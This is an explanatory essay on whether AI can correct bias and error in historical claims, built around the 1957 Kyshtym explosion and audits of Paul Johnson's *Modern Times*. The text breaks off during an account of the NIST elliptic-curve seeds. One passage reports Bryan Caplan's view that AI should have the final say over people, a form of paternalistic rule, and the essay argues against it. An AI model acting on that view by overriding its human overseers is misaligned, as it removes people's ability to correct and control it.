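# Can AI correct bias and error in historical and ideological claims, and who decides what is true?

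## What would it mean for AI to correct a historical or ideological claim?

A language model is an AI system that learns to produce text by training on a large body of it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. These models can read and compare far more documents than any historian could, so people have proposed using them to find mistakes, one-sided framing and bad reasoning in existing writing about history and politics, and some would also let them rewrite it.

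How far AI can correct a claim depends on what kind of claim it is. An archive can show that a date is wrong, but it can't settle as directly whether a history is fair. Claims about the past can concern at least five things: whether an event happened, how large it was, what caused it, which facts about it deserve mention, and how people should judge it. An ideological claim, one that people accept or reject based on political or moral commitments as well as evidence, usually combines several of these. "Soviet contempt for human life caused a nuclear disaster that killed hundreds" asserts an event, a death toll, a cause and a moral judgment, and an AI has to separate these before it can check any of them.

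### Five claims about one explosion

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste blew up at Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. The accident was named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because the plant's own closed town appeared on no published map. The Soviet government did not admit to the accident for almost 32 years.

It was therefore unclear whether the accident had happened at all. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in Britain, wrote that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals. As *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) recounts, he built his case from Soviet ecology papers that mentioned contaminated lakes and streams in passing. His witness, Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel, remembered driving through the region in 1960 past the chimneys of destroyed houses and signs telling motorists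 not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres. In *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the United States, Soran and Stillman (1982) quoted this testimony but still judged a string of minor incidents more probable than one great accident. A group from Oak Ridge, another American laboratory, had concluded from the Soviet literature two years earlier that there had been a major release, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*. Soviet officials ended the argument in June 1989 by confirming the explosion.

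Finding clean soil where Medvedev said the fallout had landed would have been strong evidence against his claim. The lack of published reports was not strong evidence against it, because the government censored the press, so no reports would have appeared whether or not a tank had exploded.

Before an AI can check a claim about size, it needs to know how the thing being measured is defined. Figures for the area contaminated by the 1957 Kyshtym accident run from about 1,000 to 23,000 square kilometres, and both can be right because the area depends on how much contamination counts. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007) gives 15,000 to 20,000 square kilometres for land with more than 3.7 kilobecquerels of strontium-90 per square metre, and about 1,000 for land above 74 kilobecquerels, the level at which the authorities moved people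 out. An AI that changed one figure to match the other would introduce an error.

The death toll is harder to establish. In 1989 the Soviet news agency Tass said there had been no casualties, while a CIA file quoted Soviet sources who spoke of hundreds killed. The Los Angeles Times reported both in *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. For later deaths, Silkin and Krestinina (2022) followed 21,384 people from the contaminated settlements over 57 years in *East Ural Radioactive Trace* and counted 1,294 deaths from cancer. The risk of dying from cancer rose by about 5% for every 100 milligrays of radiation (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 11%). The average dose was 36 milligrays, so a rough calculation attributes about two dozen of the deaths to radiation, with a range from one to about fifty. The effect is no longer statistically significant when the researchers exclude 2,055 people who had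 also lived on the Techa, a river that the plant had already polluted. The researchers work for a Russian federal agency, and their study provides little evidence about the soldiers who cleaned up the site. It doesn't support a claim that radiation caused hundreds of cancer deaths among the villagers, but it doesn't establish that nobody died either. A better count can show that such a claim is wrong, as long as the count and the claim cover the same deaths.

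Outsiders proposed many causes, including fallout from bomb tests on Novaya Zemlya (more than a thousand miles to the north), a bomb dropped to see how the plant would withstand it, a chain reaction in the waste trenches, and a chemical explosion. These would leave different traces, so evidence can rule some of them out. In *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident*, Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin (1995) heated mixtures of sodium nitrate and sodium acetate as a stand-in for the dried waste. At 370 to 385°C, the mixtures began to produce their own heat. The calculated blast, equal to 2.4 to 4.1 tonnes of TNT, could have thrown the tank's contents a kilometre into the air, the reported height of the cloud.

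They also describe how the tank came to overheat. Staff shut down its faulty heat exchanger in 1956, calculated wrongly that the waste would stay stable without cooling, and left it for over a year until a spark from a faulty instrument set off the salts. The Norwegian bulletin dates the cooling failure to the day of the explosion. A breakdown that afternoon would be closer to bad luck, while a year without cooling is negligence, so whoever decides the date also partly decides the blame. *Soviet nuclear disasters* also points to organisational causes: the haste of Stalin's bomb programme, secrecy, indifference to people's health and poor maintenance. These can't be tested in a laboratory, so the evidence would have to come from comparison, for instance with plants that handled similar waste under less pressure.

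Two accounts of the Kyshtym explosion differ on which facts deserve mention. The Norwegian bulletin covers isotopes, doses, ploughing depths and what the accident taught specialists in radiation protection, but leaves out the secrecy. Brown writes in *The Kyshtym Explosion* that the authorities left prisoners in their barracks near the blast, that children buried contaminated crops with their bare hands, and that villagers have been suing the Russian government since the early 2000s with little success. A reader could check every number in the bulletin, find no errors, and still not learn that the government gave the villagers no explanation. Evidence cannot prove an omission false, but it can show that the author had access to the missing fact, that the fact would change what a reader concludes, or that all the omissions favour the same party. Whether the fact belonged there also depends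 on what the text is for, and a technical bulletin needs to say less about censorship than a history of the Soviet Union does.

Tass explained the long silence about the accident by saying that the plant was military, and evidence can test part of that defence. According to *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012), the CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 and kept quiet to protect the image of the American nuclear industry. If so, the secrecy from then on hid little from the Soviet Union's main rival but a good deal from Soviet citizens. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about how much a state in an arms race may keep from those it endangers, and no document could settle that disagreement.

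### What can be wrong with an account

A *factual error* is a statement about a date, number, quotation or event that the available evidence contradicts. The reference entry *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste explosion* (Clarkin, 2024) calls the event a "nuclear explosion". The waste was nuclear, but the explosion was chemical. The Los Angeles Times dated Medvedev's disclosure of the explosion to 1972, four years before his article appeared in *New Scientist*. When people imagine AI correcting history, they usually have errors like these in mind.

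*Slant* is a one-sided pattern in what an account selects, omits or stresses, and it can exist even when each statement is true. A single omission is weak evidence of slant. The omission in the Norwegian bulletin, for example, may reflect only its technical purpose.

*Fallacious reasoning* is a fault in the step from evidence to conclusion. In 1979 William Stratton and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that Medvedev had probably exaggerated. They found it hard to believe that contamination on this scale could go almost undiscussed for twenty years, but this argument from silence is weak because the Soviet Union suppressed such discussion. They also assumed that the waste had been kept cool because engineers knew how to cool it. Soran and Stillman showed that years of river pollution could have led to the evacuations and burned houses, and then treated this possible explanation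 as the more probable one. Yet their own report describes how ammonium nitrate in a dried-out waste pond might explode and scatter contamination over a vast area, which is close to what happened in the tank. A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, so an AI that finds a fallacy has reason to re-examine the claim but still needs evidence about the event.

*Moral disagreement* may remain when none of these faults is present. To call it an error is to take a side.

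### Revision and distortion

Historians revise accepted accounts as part of their ordinary work. *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism* grants that in one sense every historian who does research is a revisionist, because beliefs about the past are always changing. An essay from the National Endowment for the Humanities, an American federal agency, explains that they change because the past is gone and history is people's interpretation of the incomplete evidence it left behind.

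*Historical revision* means changing an account of the past because of new evidence or better argument. *Historical distortion* means changing it against the evidence to serve a cause. Some papers call distortion "revisionism", including *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset of contested events pairs the exploded tank with the official claim that reports of radiation were rumours or foreign lies.

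Western scholars' use of the Soviet records after 1989 was revision, while that official line was distortion. The Los Alamos report is harder to classify. It was wrong, and Soran and Stillman wrote it for the US Department of Energy when, by their own account, Medvedev's allegations bore heavily on American plans for nuclear waste. Rabl counts statements of this kind as playing down the accident. But a mistaken conclusion and a client with a stake in the matter do not show that Soran and Stillman wrote against evidence they believed. A language model that has only the text may detect the mistake, but evidence of motive is usually in letters, drafts and instructions. A charge of distortion therefore needs more support than a charge of error.

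### Flagging, supplying evidence and replacing

Suppose someone gives Clarkin's entry to an AI. The AI could *flag* the words "nuclear explosion" as doubtful. It could *supply evidence*, such as the heating experiments of Kabakchi and colleagues. Or it could *replace* the phrase with "chemical explosion" and return a clean text.

A flag draws attention to a claim without changing its wording or settling whether it is true. A mistaken flag wastes some of the reader's time, although unflagged claims may start to look sound. An AI that presents evidence has more influence, because it chooses which documents the reader sees and in what order. On the death toll, it could present the Tass statement, the CIA file or the cancer study, and each alone would leave a different impression. The reader can at least open the documents and look for others. But if the AI replaces the claim, the reader sees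 the new conclusion without the original wording, and may never learn that there was a dispute. If other people then copy the new version, they also copy any mistake in it.

The difference hardly matters with "nuclear" and "chemical", since the evidence clearly supports one answer. It matters much more if the AI replaces "no casualties" with a number, or adds the barefoot children to a technical bulletin, because it is then writing history. The historian Marnie Hughes-Warrington holds that historical claims are only "partially grounded", meaning that they refer to evidence outside themselves and can be tested against it. According to the publisher's announcement of her book, *The rise of 'artificial historians'*, AI systems do not show how they select, weigh and interpret their sources. Replacing a claim without notes is about the worst case of this problem.

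### Where people's choices enter a language model

Developers first *pretrain* a language model on a very large corpus, where it learns to predict each next piece of text from what comes before. People decide which texts and languages go into the corpus and what to filter out. Earlier choices also affect its contents, such as which archives opened and which documents a library scanned. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting likely text, whether or not anyone has checked it. Ortu and colleagues asked a model, without naming Kyshtym, to write a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident of 1957. It described a dam breach on 24 August that swept away villages and killed hundreds, but no such event appears in their reference account.

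In *post-training*, the developer shapes how the model answers by training it further on example answers, people's ratings of its answers or written principles. To rate answers at scale, developers often use a reward model, which is a second model that learns to score them. People decide what counts as a good answer, including whether it should give one death toll or a range, and whether "both sides have a point" earns a high mark. Ortu and colleagues warn that the few organisations that control training data and later training could, in principle, favour the narratives they prefer.

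How the model is used also affects its answers. A company that offers the model to the public can add a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. An instruction to rely on official sources would have produced a different account of Kyshtym in 1988 than in 1990. Many systems also *search* for sources before they answer, and somebody has designed the ranking of those sources. Finally, the user's wording matters, because "What happened at Kyshtym?" and "Why did the West exaggerate Kyshtym?" call for different answers.

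### By what standard?

If such a system had been correcting Medvedev's book in 1982 and its standard had been the official record of the country concerned, it would have removed the explosion. Relying on the most recent expert report, from Los Alamos, would have led it to a similar conclusion. Counting sceptical publications would also have misled it, because Stillman was an author of both the *Science* article and the Los Alamos report. The Oak Ridge analysis would have led it to favour Medvedev's account, but someone would have had to tell it, or train it, to trust that analysis over the others.

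The admission of 1989 eventually showed which standard would have worked best for claims about the explosion itself. But no archive can show how much space a short history should give to the prisoners in the barracks, or how to weigh military secrecy against a village's right to know. Researchers who measure bias call their reference point a neutrality baseline, and they have not agreed on one. So whenever an AI offers a correction, whether it flags a date or rewrites a chapter, we can also ask the people who built and instructed it what standard it applies.

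## Who proposes that AI should correct the human record, and on what grounds?

Archivists, AI researchers, philosophers and an economist have suggested that AI could help correct what people write or believe. Their proposals range from using AI to search an archive to letting it overrule people. Nearly all start from a defect in human judgement that a machine might not share.

### What the National Archives suggested

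In April 2023 a claim spread that the US National Archives, which keeps the federal government's permanent records, wanted AI to rewrite American history. Climateer Investing's *In AI We Trust* (2023) repeats an article in which Congressman Thomas Massie accuses the agency's Chief Innovation Officer of wanting this. The New York Sun's *National Archives Suggests Artificial Intelligence Could Erase ‘Inherent Bias’* describes a wish to "remove or rewrite certain aspects of American history".

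The wording behind these reports goes back at least to 8 April 2021, when the National Archives and Virginia Tech opened a series of online workshops on AI. In the Archives' *Welcome Remarks for Virginia Tech/NARA Artificial Intelligence Conference*, the speaker calls many federal records "inherently biased" because most of them came from "a particular race and sex of people in power". He adds that the agency must consider, in all its work with technology, how to "recognize and mitigate this bias as we provide access". The published text doesn't name the speaker, but he mentions setting up the agency's Task Force on Racism, which David Ferriero created when he was Archivist of the United States.

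The 2023 reports attribute similar words to the Chief Innovation Officer, a post Pamela Wright had held since 2012. She may have reused the passage in a later talk, since the reports also quote a complaint about "unsophisticated" search that Ferriero did not make in his welcome. She does not propose changing a document in any of the remarks they quote.

"As we provide access" refers to describing records and helping the public find them. Ferriero explained in the National Archives' *Exploring the Future Together* (2021) that the agency could not describe its growing digital collection by hand. Its AI projects have since included a tool that searches by meaning instead of exact words, and another that finds and blacks out personal information, according to the National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases*. The workshops dwelt on a different bias, the AI's own,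 which Virginia Tech's *Ensuring Scholarly Access to Government Archives and Records* calls a theme of all the sessions. One participant, Altman (2021), in *Users, Bias, and Sustainability in AI*, preferred to talk about including more voices rather than eradicating bias, because the historical record contains so much prejudice. She also thought that the tolerable error rate depends on the user. Archivists can catch a bad catalogue entry, but a veteran who relies on service papers to claim benefits needs them to be correct.

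The Archives did plan to change some wording, though not with AI and not in the records. *New Document* (Price, 2022) reproduces Ferriero's announcement of principles for updating harmful language in catalogue descriptions and in the standard terms that identify who created a record. Ferriero, in *Valuing Equity and Diversity*, calls the records themselves "the raw materials of history" and defends a general warning banner above the catalogue. So the agency was flagging its whole collection, replacing some of its own descriptions and hoping that AI would bring up more of the relevant documents. This is far from rewriting history, but whoever tunes the search and the descriptions still affects which histories researchers write, because researchers can only use what they find.

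### Finnveden and Caplan on AI as a truth-seeker

In *Project ideas*, Lukas Finnveden thinks advanced AI could help people learn the truth and agree on it, for three reasons. People could be far more confident that an AI is truth-seeking and honest than they usually can be about another person. Skilled investigation would become cheap, so hard questions could get the overwhelming evidence that only easy ones get now. Researchers can also control an AI's training data, so they can test whether it reaches the right answer to a question when that answer isn't in the data.

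The Kyshtym explosion could serve as such a test. A developer would train a model only on documents from before the Soviet admission of June 1989, then ask it whether nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals. One correct answer could be a lucky guess, but good results on hundreds of similar questions would justify some trust in the model. Finnveden hopes that methods that succeed on questions with known answers will also work where nobody knows the answer, as in much of philosophy. His case for ideological claims depends mostly on this hope. A model that is good at predicting what an archive will reveal may not be good at deciding what a fair history of the Soviet Union would include, and developers have no known answers to test it against on that question.

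Finnveden's claim about motives also depends, in some cases, on significant progress on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. He warns that AI may become much better than people at persuasion, and that beliefs could then depend on what the controllers of AI want. Yet he sees a reason to start early, because opponents in a controversy may be able to agree that an AI method is reliable while nobody knows which side it will favour. Once the method has contradicted one side, that side has a motive to reject it.

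The economist Bryan Caplan thinks AI systems already deserve this kind of trust. In 2026, after a friend used Anthropic's Claude to find hundreds of errors in Paul Johnson's history *Modern Times*, he wrote on his blog, Bet On It, that AIs are "so much more truth-seeking and morally decent than almost any human". He doesn't believe they are conscious, only that they simulate such a mind amazingly well. He expects humans to keep the final say but would rather they didn't, because he prefers paternalistic rule by AI to rule by demagogues. Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia is based on a similar confidence in AI.

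Caplan was impressed partly by ChatGPT's candour. It had found only about a dozen errors in the same book, and when he asked why it had missed so many, it gave him a good answer to a question that he thinks would make people blanch. A system with no reputation to protect loses nothing by admitting failure, which is an advantage in a fact-checker. But people chose the book and told Claude to look for errors in it. The friend, Ariel Krakowski, concluded more narrowly that AI can resolve factual questions pretty well but can only offer evidence for either side of more subjective ones. Krakowski's view fits the evidence better than Caplan's, because checking the facts in one book doesn't test moral decency or fitness to rule.

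### Philosophers on a better judge

Philosophers imagined a judge without human defects long before language models existed. In 1952 Roderick Firth used one in his *ideal observer theory* to explain what moral statements mean. Under this theory, calling an act wrong is saying that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance with disapproval. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, list the observer's six traits. It knows every non-ethical fact, can hold all those facts in mind at once, has no stake in the outcome, is free of passion, judges consistently, and is otherwise like a normal person.

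Firth's observer has to know all the facts, not just the morally relevant ones, because picking out the relevant ones would already assume an answer to what morality is. But anyone who writes history, human or machine, has to select facts, and so needs the standard of relevance that Firth deliberately left out.

Giubilini and Savulescu accept this consequence when they turn the theory into a design. They argue that people fail to gather the facts, apply their own principles and act on their conclusions. In the 1990s, for example, plague outbreaks in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria caused more illness but led to none. Sudden outbreaks alarm people more than steady losses do. The *artificial moral advisor* would collect the facts and work out what the user's own values require, so its advice would always take the form "if these are your principles,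 you ought to do this". A Catholic could use a Catholic version and a utilitarian a utilitarian one, within basic limits set by a panel of moral experts. *Limitations of Computational Morality* objects that such proposals assume that moral expertise exists and that a machine can have it.

An advisor like this could help with political writing by detecting double standards. If a reader condemned the Soviet government for hiding the Kyshtym explosion from the people it endangered, the advisor could point out that the CIA's silence raises the same question. But it could not tell the reader how much secrecy matters. Giubilini and Savulescu also admit that users would judge its answers by the values they gave it, so a mistake in those values could go uncorrected. They hope surprising answers will sometimes make people reconsider.

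Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, prefer a machine that helps people reason. Their assistant would ask questions, supply facts, clarify concepts and expose bad arguments, but leave the conclusion to the user. In 1979, for example, it could have asked the scientists who doubted Medvedev how many reports of an explosion they would expect to find in a censored press. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that people who simply obey a machine stay passive and take their reasons from its designer. He thinks a machine that uses their mental shortcuts to steer them is no better, because it bypasses their reasoning. However, *AI Moral Enhancement* notes that Lara and Deckers also want their assistant to assess whether a judgement is ethically plausible, which hints that it has moral content of its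 own and may not be neutral.

One reason people might need so much help comes from Evan Williams, who argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that present-day society is probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. One of his arguments is inductive. Nearly every past society did things that later generations found monstrous, and most of its members saw nothing wrong, so it would be surprising if ours were the exception. He also argues that a society can go wrong in many ways. It has to be right about who counts morally, what is good for them and what it owes to strangers, among much else, and a single serious mistake could be catastrophic. To take some invented numbers, a society with a 95% chance of getting each of twenty independent questions right would have only a 36% chance of getting them all right.

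Williams concludes that societies should put resources into finding their moral errors and stay flexible enough to act on what they find. His argument supports searching for errors but gives no reason to think an AI would be good at it. If anything, it is a reason for caution, because an AI that has learned today's moral opinions will tend to miss the same errors that people miss today.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to design around this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Because programmers' morality might be mistaken, he proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be, and should act where those wishes agree. One of his stated aims was to leave room for moral growth instead of freezing the programmers' values. For example, a powerful AI built around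 slaveholders' morality would have preserved slavery, while one built around what they would have wanted after learning and reflecting more might have ended it. The programmers still have to decide whose wishes count and how to extrapolate them, and nobody can check the result with the improved people because they are hypothetical.

### The argument, premise by premise

Not all of these writers would accept every step, but the general case for AI as a corrector of the record runs as follows:

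1. Interest, loyalty and limited memory distort human accounts of the past and of politics.
2. AI lacks these defects, or has less of them.
3. So AI can see errors that people miss.

Caplan needs a further step, that whoever sees errors best should also have the final say.

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), also by Finnveden, attributes the poor state of people's beliefs to political and self-serving incentives as well as a shortage of evidence. The Soviet and American silences about Kyshtym both fit that description. But people's biases differ. Medvedev had no reason to protect either government, and he kept the question open.

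Of these defects, AI clearly does better on memory. The answer is mixed for interest, because a model has no career to protect, but the company that trains it has customers, owners and governments to please. Loyalty is the hardest case. A model has no homeland or party, but it learns from text by people who do, and it can pick up their assumptions without having their reasons for them.

An opinion piece in Salon (2026) makes the strongest form of this objection, calling AI "inherently incapable of producing an accurate image of the past" because of the data behind it. Researchers who study archives make a more careful version. Foka, Griffin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tracing the bias loop* that digital technologies both inherit and amplify the prejudices in older paper records. In *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?*, Jaillant, Mitchell and colleagues (2025)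 think that AI can make colonial-era documents easier to find, but also warn of its risks. Ferriero's remark supports the same objection. If people of one race and sex wrote most federal records, then a model that learns from those records learns mostly from what those people wrote, so the bias that makes correction seem necessary is also a reason to doubt the model's corrections.

Still, "inherently incapable" goes too far. Historians routinely learn from biased sources by comparing them with one another, as Medvedev did with Soviet ecology papers, and a model could do the same on a larger scale. It could identify the contradiction between the Soviet news agency and the CIA's informants on the death toll, assess which of them was in a position to know, and check the population records. It could also give extra weight to statements that hurt the speaker's own side, such as the Soviet admission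 of 1989. A model trained on a distorted record doesn't have to repeat the distortion if the record also contains the means of exposing it.

AI cannot always correct the record by comparing sources. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history* cautions that archives do not give direct access to the past and may be incomplete. If nobody wrote down what happened to the prisoners near the Mayak plant, or if officials destroyed the file, a model has nothing to compare. If the file exists but is classified, or sits unscanned in a regional archive, the model has to rely on what others have written about it. Comparison also fails when the accounts all repeat one source, because any errors in that source appear in all of them.

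A model can also fail in a subtler way, even when every document is available. It must judge which sources are credible when accounts conflict, and it learned how to do so from the same record. A model that had learned to trust weapons laboratories over exiled geneticists could have had every document about Kyshtym and still accepted Los Alamos's account. The sources also cannot settle what deserves mention or blame.

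As a partial check, Finnveden suggests in the Forethought piece that groups with different politics could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the systems tend to converge. Agreement would be good evidence if the groups had used different data and methods. If they had all started from much the same web pages, agreement might only reflect what those pages have in common.

AI can catch errors that people miss, though, even if it is no less biased than they are, as long as it makes different mistakes. A historian and a model with different blind spots can each catch errors that the other misses. But Caplan's further step would require AI to be wrong less often than people on contested questions as well as on dates, and people would need some way of knowing that it was.

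## How well can AI find factual errors in works of history?

In August 2026, Krakowski, a software engineer at Google, ran the audit of *Modern Times* that so impressed Caplan. Johnson's 784-page history of the twentieth century is full of exact dates, populations, exchange rates, casualty totals and quotations, so it contains far more checkable claims than a book of broad generalisations would.

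### The audit of *Modern Times*

Krakowski gave a PDF of the book to Claude Cowork, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude plan long tasks, look things up and run code. Claude went through the whole text, flagged claims that looked doubtful and researched them. It verified some of the flags and put the results on a web page. Krakowski used Claude Opus 5 on a $20-a-month subscription and hit its usage limits a few times.

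Claude reported 460 factual errors, 117 framing problems and 23 contradictions. Many of the errors were very minor. At first it had verified only 84 of its flags, chosen as the clearest cases, and it upheld 80 of them. When Krakowski had it check a random sample of the rest, Johnson turned out not to have made the mistake in about 15% of cases. That cut the estimated number of real errors from about 600 to about 500.

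Even the lower figure probably overstates the number of factual errors. The three categories add up to exactly 600, so the estimate seems to include the framing problems, which are not factual errors. If 15% of the 460 factual flags were false, about 390 factual errors would remain.

The 15% is uncertain. Claude withdrew nine flags in all. If four of those were the failures among the selected 84, the other five came from the random sample, and a 15% rate means that sample had about 33 flags. A sample that small is compatible with a false-positive rate from 5% to 32%, which would leave about 430 to 570 real problems of all three kinds.

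Caplan also asked ChatGPT to check Claude's work. ChatGPT reviewed Claude's table of the sixty errors that readers most needed to know about, and noticed that it had only 59 rows. It rated 50 to 52 of the corrections essentially right and another four or five basically right but in need of qualification. It concluded that in the other four, about 7% of the table, Claude was substantially wrong or had failed to show that Johnson had made a mistake. But ChatGPT may make some of the same mistakes as Claude, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a specialist's would be.

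In its own list of Johnson's errors, ChatGPT wrongly claimed that he had written that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, rather than the First, protects the press. Claude pointed out that Johnson wrote "First Amendment" on page 651, and that "Fourth Amendment" appears nowhere in the 1991 edition. Krakowski suspects that an online comment misled ChatGPT, perhaps one about a different edition. ChatGPT had given no page numbers, so a reader could not easily have discovered that the sentence wasn't in the book. This kind of mistake is much easier to catch when an AI has to quote the passage and cite the page.

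A count of five hundred errors means little without a comparison, so Krakowski had Claude check part of H.G. Wells's *A Short History of the World*, from the French Revolution to 1919. The error rate was more than twice Johnson's, even counting only facts that people already knew when Wells published. This doesn't show that Wells was the more careless historian. His text was short enough for Claude to review every flagged claim, and it has more facts per page. If the error rate is also per page, a denser book will have a higher rate even if its author is just as careful. A fair comparison would divide the errors by the number of checkable claims and put both books through the same procedure. Krakowski has published a reusable set of instructions so that others can check books consistently.

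### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a fact-checker works. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, define them for an AI that looks for mistakes in scientific papers:

- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real mistakes.
- *Recall* is the share of all the real mistakes that the checker flags.

A checker has to be judged on both precision and recall, because it can get perfect precision by flagging one glaring error in a book and missing the rest, or perfect recall by flagging every sentence, including the correct ones.

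For *Modern Times*, precision was 95% (80 out of 84) among the selected flags and about 85% in the random sample. The first figure is higher because Claude had chosen the clearest cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checker raises 600 flags, of which 200 look clear and 400 doubtful. If 95% of the clear flags and 80% of the doubtful ones are right, its overall precision is 85%, but anyone who verifies only the clear flags will report 95%.

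The audit gives no figure for recall, the share of the book's errors that Claude found, because nobody knows how many errors the book contains. Claude probably missed some, because it only spot-checked the footnotes and had no access to most of the books that Johnson cites. If Johnson misquoted an obscure memoir, Claude would have had little chance of noticing.

Researchers can measure recall by planting errors. Bianchi and colleagues took five AI papers that members of their team had co-written and made three altered copies of each, with six mistakes per copy. Their checker, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, found 60% of the 90 planted mistakes. It did best on mathematics and formulas (67%) and worse on ordinary text (56%), which makes up most of a history book. To measure precision, the researchers examined 316 flags on 60 other published papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. That is close to the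 figure for *Modern Times*, although the material is very different.

The checker could also propose a correct fix for about 76% of the mistakes it identified. It could not correctly fix the other quarter or so, which is a reason to let an AI flag errors before letting it replace text.

Recall has improved quickly since then. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on economics papers that evaluate public policies. In early 2025 the best models caught about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 they caught five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. The 99% result comes from papers with one error each, of kinds the researchers had defined in advance. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, and the models' stated confidence is still a poor guide to which findings need human review. *Modern Times* may contain hundreds of errors,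 of kinds nobody listed beforehand, so the 99% result doesn't imply similar recall for a book like Johnson's.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

One way to test a checker is to plant errors in a published history and count how many it finds, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the author's own. Another method estimates the number of errors in the original text from the overlap between two separate audits. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch.

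Suppose that audit A finds *n*₁ real errors, audit B finds *n*₂, and *m* errors appear on both lists. The share of B's errors that A also found, *m*/*n*₂, is an estimate of A's recall. A's recall is also *n*₁/*N*, where *N* is the unknown total. Setting the two equal gives:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

In a hypothetical example, audit A finds 400 real errors and audit B finds 300, with 200 in common. The estimated total is 400 × 300 / 200 = 600. Together the audits found 500 different errors, so about 100 remain undiscovered.

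The formula assumes that the audits are independent, so that an error A has missed is no harder for B to find than any other. Two language models may well break this assumption. If the book contains 1,000 errors, but 400 of them can be detected only in archives that nobody has scanned, neither model can find those 400. If A catches two-thirds of the other 600 and B catches half, their lists will again contain 400 and 300 errors, with about 200 in common. The estimate is still 600, but the audits have missed 500 errors instead of 100. The estimate is also too low, though by less, whenever both auditors find the obvious errors and overlook the subtle ones.

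False positives can instead push the estimate up. If A's list also contained 70 false positives and B's had 50 different ones, the formula would give 470 × 350 / 200, or about 820. Someone has to remove the false positives before applying the formula.

Caplan's two checks of *Modern Times* can't provide such an estimate. ChatGPT's own list was too short, and its later review covered only what Claude had already flagged. A historian who reads the relevant languages and has worked in the archives would be a better second auditor than another model.

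### When experts check the flags

Precision also depends on what kind of claim the AI is checking. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a trial in which a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara used AI to check a few dozen published papers in fields he knew. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five by working through the mathematics himself. One was in a proof he had co-written and had long had doubts about. Five out of five is a good result, but the sample is small. A checker whose flags are right only 55% of the time would get five out of five about once in twenty trials. He also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

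A larger audit in astrophysics went worse. In November 2026, a widely shared post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers. Durrett (2026) argues in *In defense of astrophysics* that many of these errors are the AI's, not the scientists'. The post described an audit of 50,000 papers, but most received only a shallow screen for problems such as plagiarism and retractions, which found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

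Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine a few of the flags on papers he knew. The first flag concerned a paper's conclusion that simulations of galaxies match observations. Torrey thought this wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, so he did not count it as an error. He added that Claude's proposed correction relied too heavily on one way of calibrating the measurements, which specialists generally avoid using by itself. His review covered too few flags to estimate the precision of the whole audit, but it shows how an AI can mistake a defensible judgement for an error. The same could easily happen in history, for instance when an author prefers one of several published death tolls.

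### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

A calculation can sometimes settle a historical question. Many websites prove their identity with digital signatures that rely on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. In 2000 NIST, the US standards agency, published a set of these curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that each came from a "seed", a long number that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Some people worried that the NSA had picked seeds that produced secretly weak curves.

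The accepted story came from people's memories. According to it, Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who supplied the seeds, made them in 1997 by putting a joking English sentence through a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number of fixed length. One acquaintance recalled the sentence as something like "Jerry deserves a raise." Solinas had forgotten the exact words, and every phrase he tried later failed to match. He died in 2023, and that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for recovering the original inputs. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, he advised password crackers to try English phrases that mentioned Solinas, but warned that details of these second-hand recollections could be wrong.

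In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude where the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from, without mentioning the story that they came from a sentence. Claude found the answer in less than half an hour, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock. People had remembered the date roughly correctly but the method wrongly, so earlier searchers were looking for the wrong thing.

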